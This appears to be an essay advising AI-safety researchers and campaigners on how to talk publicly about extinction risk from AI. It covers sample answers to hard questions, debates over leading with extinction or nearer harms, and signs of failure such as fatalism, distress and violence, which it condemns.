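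The headline is less dramatic than most that appeared, and an editor might find it dull. The survey gives readers some idea of whether Hubinger's view is unusual, though it covers a broader event and has no end date. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* came close to this, with the number, the period and the speaker in its headline. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* used the verbs "admitted" and "confessed" for things Hubinger had volunteered, which makes an open statement sound like a guilty secret. An online report can embed the original posts, as HuffPost Greece did, so that readers can check the wording.

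### Answers to three questions

The answers below are also untested, and a speaker should use one only if it is true of her. Each question has at least one answer that concedes the questioner's point.

*Why do you still work there?* A safety researcher might answer, "I think the danger would be greater if I left, because I work on reducing it. I can't prove that. If the company stopped publishing what we find, I would go." Listeners can hold her to that last sentence. She should also mention any shares she owns, since listeners will wonder whether she has any. A researcher with doubts could say, "I'm not sure I should. I'm well paid, and it's easy to believe my own job is the exception. People I respect have left for the reason you're giving."

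A company head needs a different answer, because she decides what the company builds. Nate Soares suggests one in a reply to a reader of his post, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). In the reply, an imaginary AI developer says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, that he is trying anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person, and that ideally every AI company would shut down. Soares calls the statement courageous, if true, and the conduct perhaps a bit cowardly.

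If a listener asks "Who agreed to this?", an honest answer is "Almost nobody outside the industry. You didn't, and you can't opt out. I think elected governments should decide whether we may continue, and I'd accept it if they said no." A speaker who would lobby against such a decision must leave out the last sentence. A speaker shouldn't reply that the risk is small or that AI may cure diseases, because the listener didn't ask about either. If she thinks the benefits justify going ahead without consent, she can say so: "Nobody agreed to it. I think it's worth doing anyway, and I understand why that makes you angry."

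*What should I do?* A speaker could say: "You can't do much alone, but governments can do a lot, and they pay attention to voters. Write to your representative and ask whether they'd support independent safety tests before companies release new models. Then you can get on with your life, because worrying all evening won't make anyone safer." She should replace the safety tests with whatever policy she favours. If she doesn't favour any, it is better to admit it: "I don't know. I've worked on this for years and I don't have a plan I trust, so I won't invent one." That will disappoint people, and the research on fear appeals suggests that fewer will act, but a made-up answer could lead them to support something useless.

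### Whether to lead with extinction or nearer harms

Soares thinks that people who fear extinction from AI should say so plainly, including to politicians. He describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

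Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to write openly about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped write it concluded that a milder version might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because he thinks politicians saw such bills as attempts to protect established companies from competition, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask only for annual reports.

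Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. He puts more weight on the response to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. That is encouraging, but most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment, and people who agree to endorse a book aren't typical listeners. Soares was also asking readers to buy the book.

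Other campaigners prefer to start with harms that people already feel. A message test by Trippenbach and colleagues gives this approach some support, since messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the campaigner Alex McCoy says that conversations about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, says extinction is his main concern, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

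Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that campaigning on other worries about AI will lead people to focus on extinction. He told Transformer that a popular movement trying to address everyone's worries might end up dropping extinction. A ban on data centres can attract support without being good policy, and a badly run campaign could also waste the credibility experts now have.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because choosing what to talk about first is different from hiding what one believes. A campaigner who cares about both jobs and extinction can open with jobs without deceiving anyone. If she cares only about extinction and talks about jobs because they poll well, her listeners will have reason to feel tricked when they find out. She can test herself by asking whether a listener who later read her private messages would be surprised by what worries her most. If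 so, she should tell him beforehand.

People can also be candid about a low estimate. One of Soares's readers rejected the claim that everyone will die but agreed that people should state whatever they believe without embarrassment, so someone who puts the risk at 2% should say so. Another reader warned against talking as if the danger were obvious when the audience doesn't find it so, because people then hesitate to ask their real questions. Soares accepted this and said he didn't want anyone to pretend.

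*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* criticises campaigners for unexplained jargon, such as calling AI models "shoggoths" after a fictional monster. It also argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject and gets harder after a failed attempt, so a careless first warning may make them harder to persuade later. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about such risks, replied that his group's research found the most effective messenger was a leading AI professor on a trusted channel, and that longer items had more effect. If he is right, a short post by an employee is a poor way to introduce the subject.

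### When wording can't help

Some listeners fully understand a statement and are angry because the company is still building AI. A clearer draft may make more people angry, since fewer will misunderstand it. If the statement was meant to inform, their anger doesn't mean it failed.

A tester can identify these listeners by asking, "What would this person have to say for you to feel differently?" If they answer that the company would have to stop, or let somebody else decide, another draft won't help. The company can change what it does, for example by submitting to an outside regulator with the power to refuse permission, or accept that these people will go on objecting. It shouldn't hire someone to make the same conduct sound better. Coxon's warning was vague, but giving up his job and shares probably did more for his credibility than clearer wording would have.

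### Signs of failure

After publication, the speaker should look for four kinds of trouble.

The first is fatalism. If people reply that humanity is finished anyway, they have probably mistaken a 10% risk for a near certainty or see no way to reduce it. If she expects humanity to survive, she can repeat that. She can also explain what would lower the risk.

Distress is harder to see, because the people who suffer most may not reply. Testers should tell volunteers beforehand that the text is about human extinction and that they can stop at any time. They can also tell volunteers where to find support at the end of each session. Researchers who interviewed adolescents about HIV gave them the number of a national AIDS hotline afterwards. A speaker who gets a message from somebody in despair should reply personally and point them to professional help, not argue about the percentage.

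Newspapers may also report a personal estimate as company policy. The speaker should ask for a correction the same day, before other outlets copy the mistake. It helps to have a one-sentence correction ready: "That figure is mine, and the company hasn't published one."

The most serious sign is hostility towards individuals. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI and, according to Transformer, was reportedly carrying a list of other AI executives' home addresses. Many social media users cheered the attack. PauseAI, a campaign group whose online forum the man had reportedly used, condemned the attack and all other violence.

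Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate warnings haven't led to comparable attacks on oil executives. One movement can't prove this, but the argument fits the research on efficacy, since a frightened person who knows of a lawful action has an alternative to despair or violence.

Speakers can at least avoid encouraging attacks. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the companies' labs. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. Because listeners can't know what a speaker meant, speakers should criticise decisions and companies, never joke about force, and say plainly that violence is wrong. If anyone replies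 with a threat against a named person, the speaker should report it to the police.
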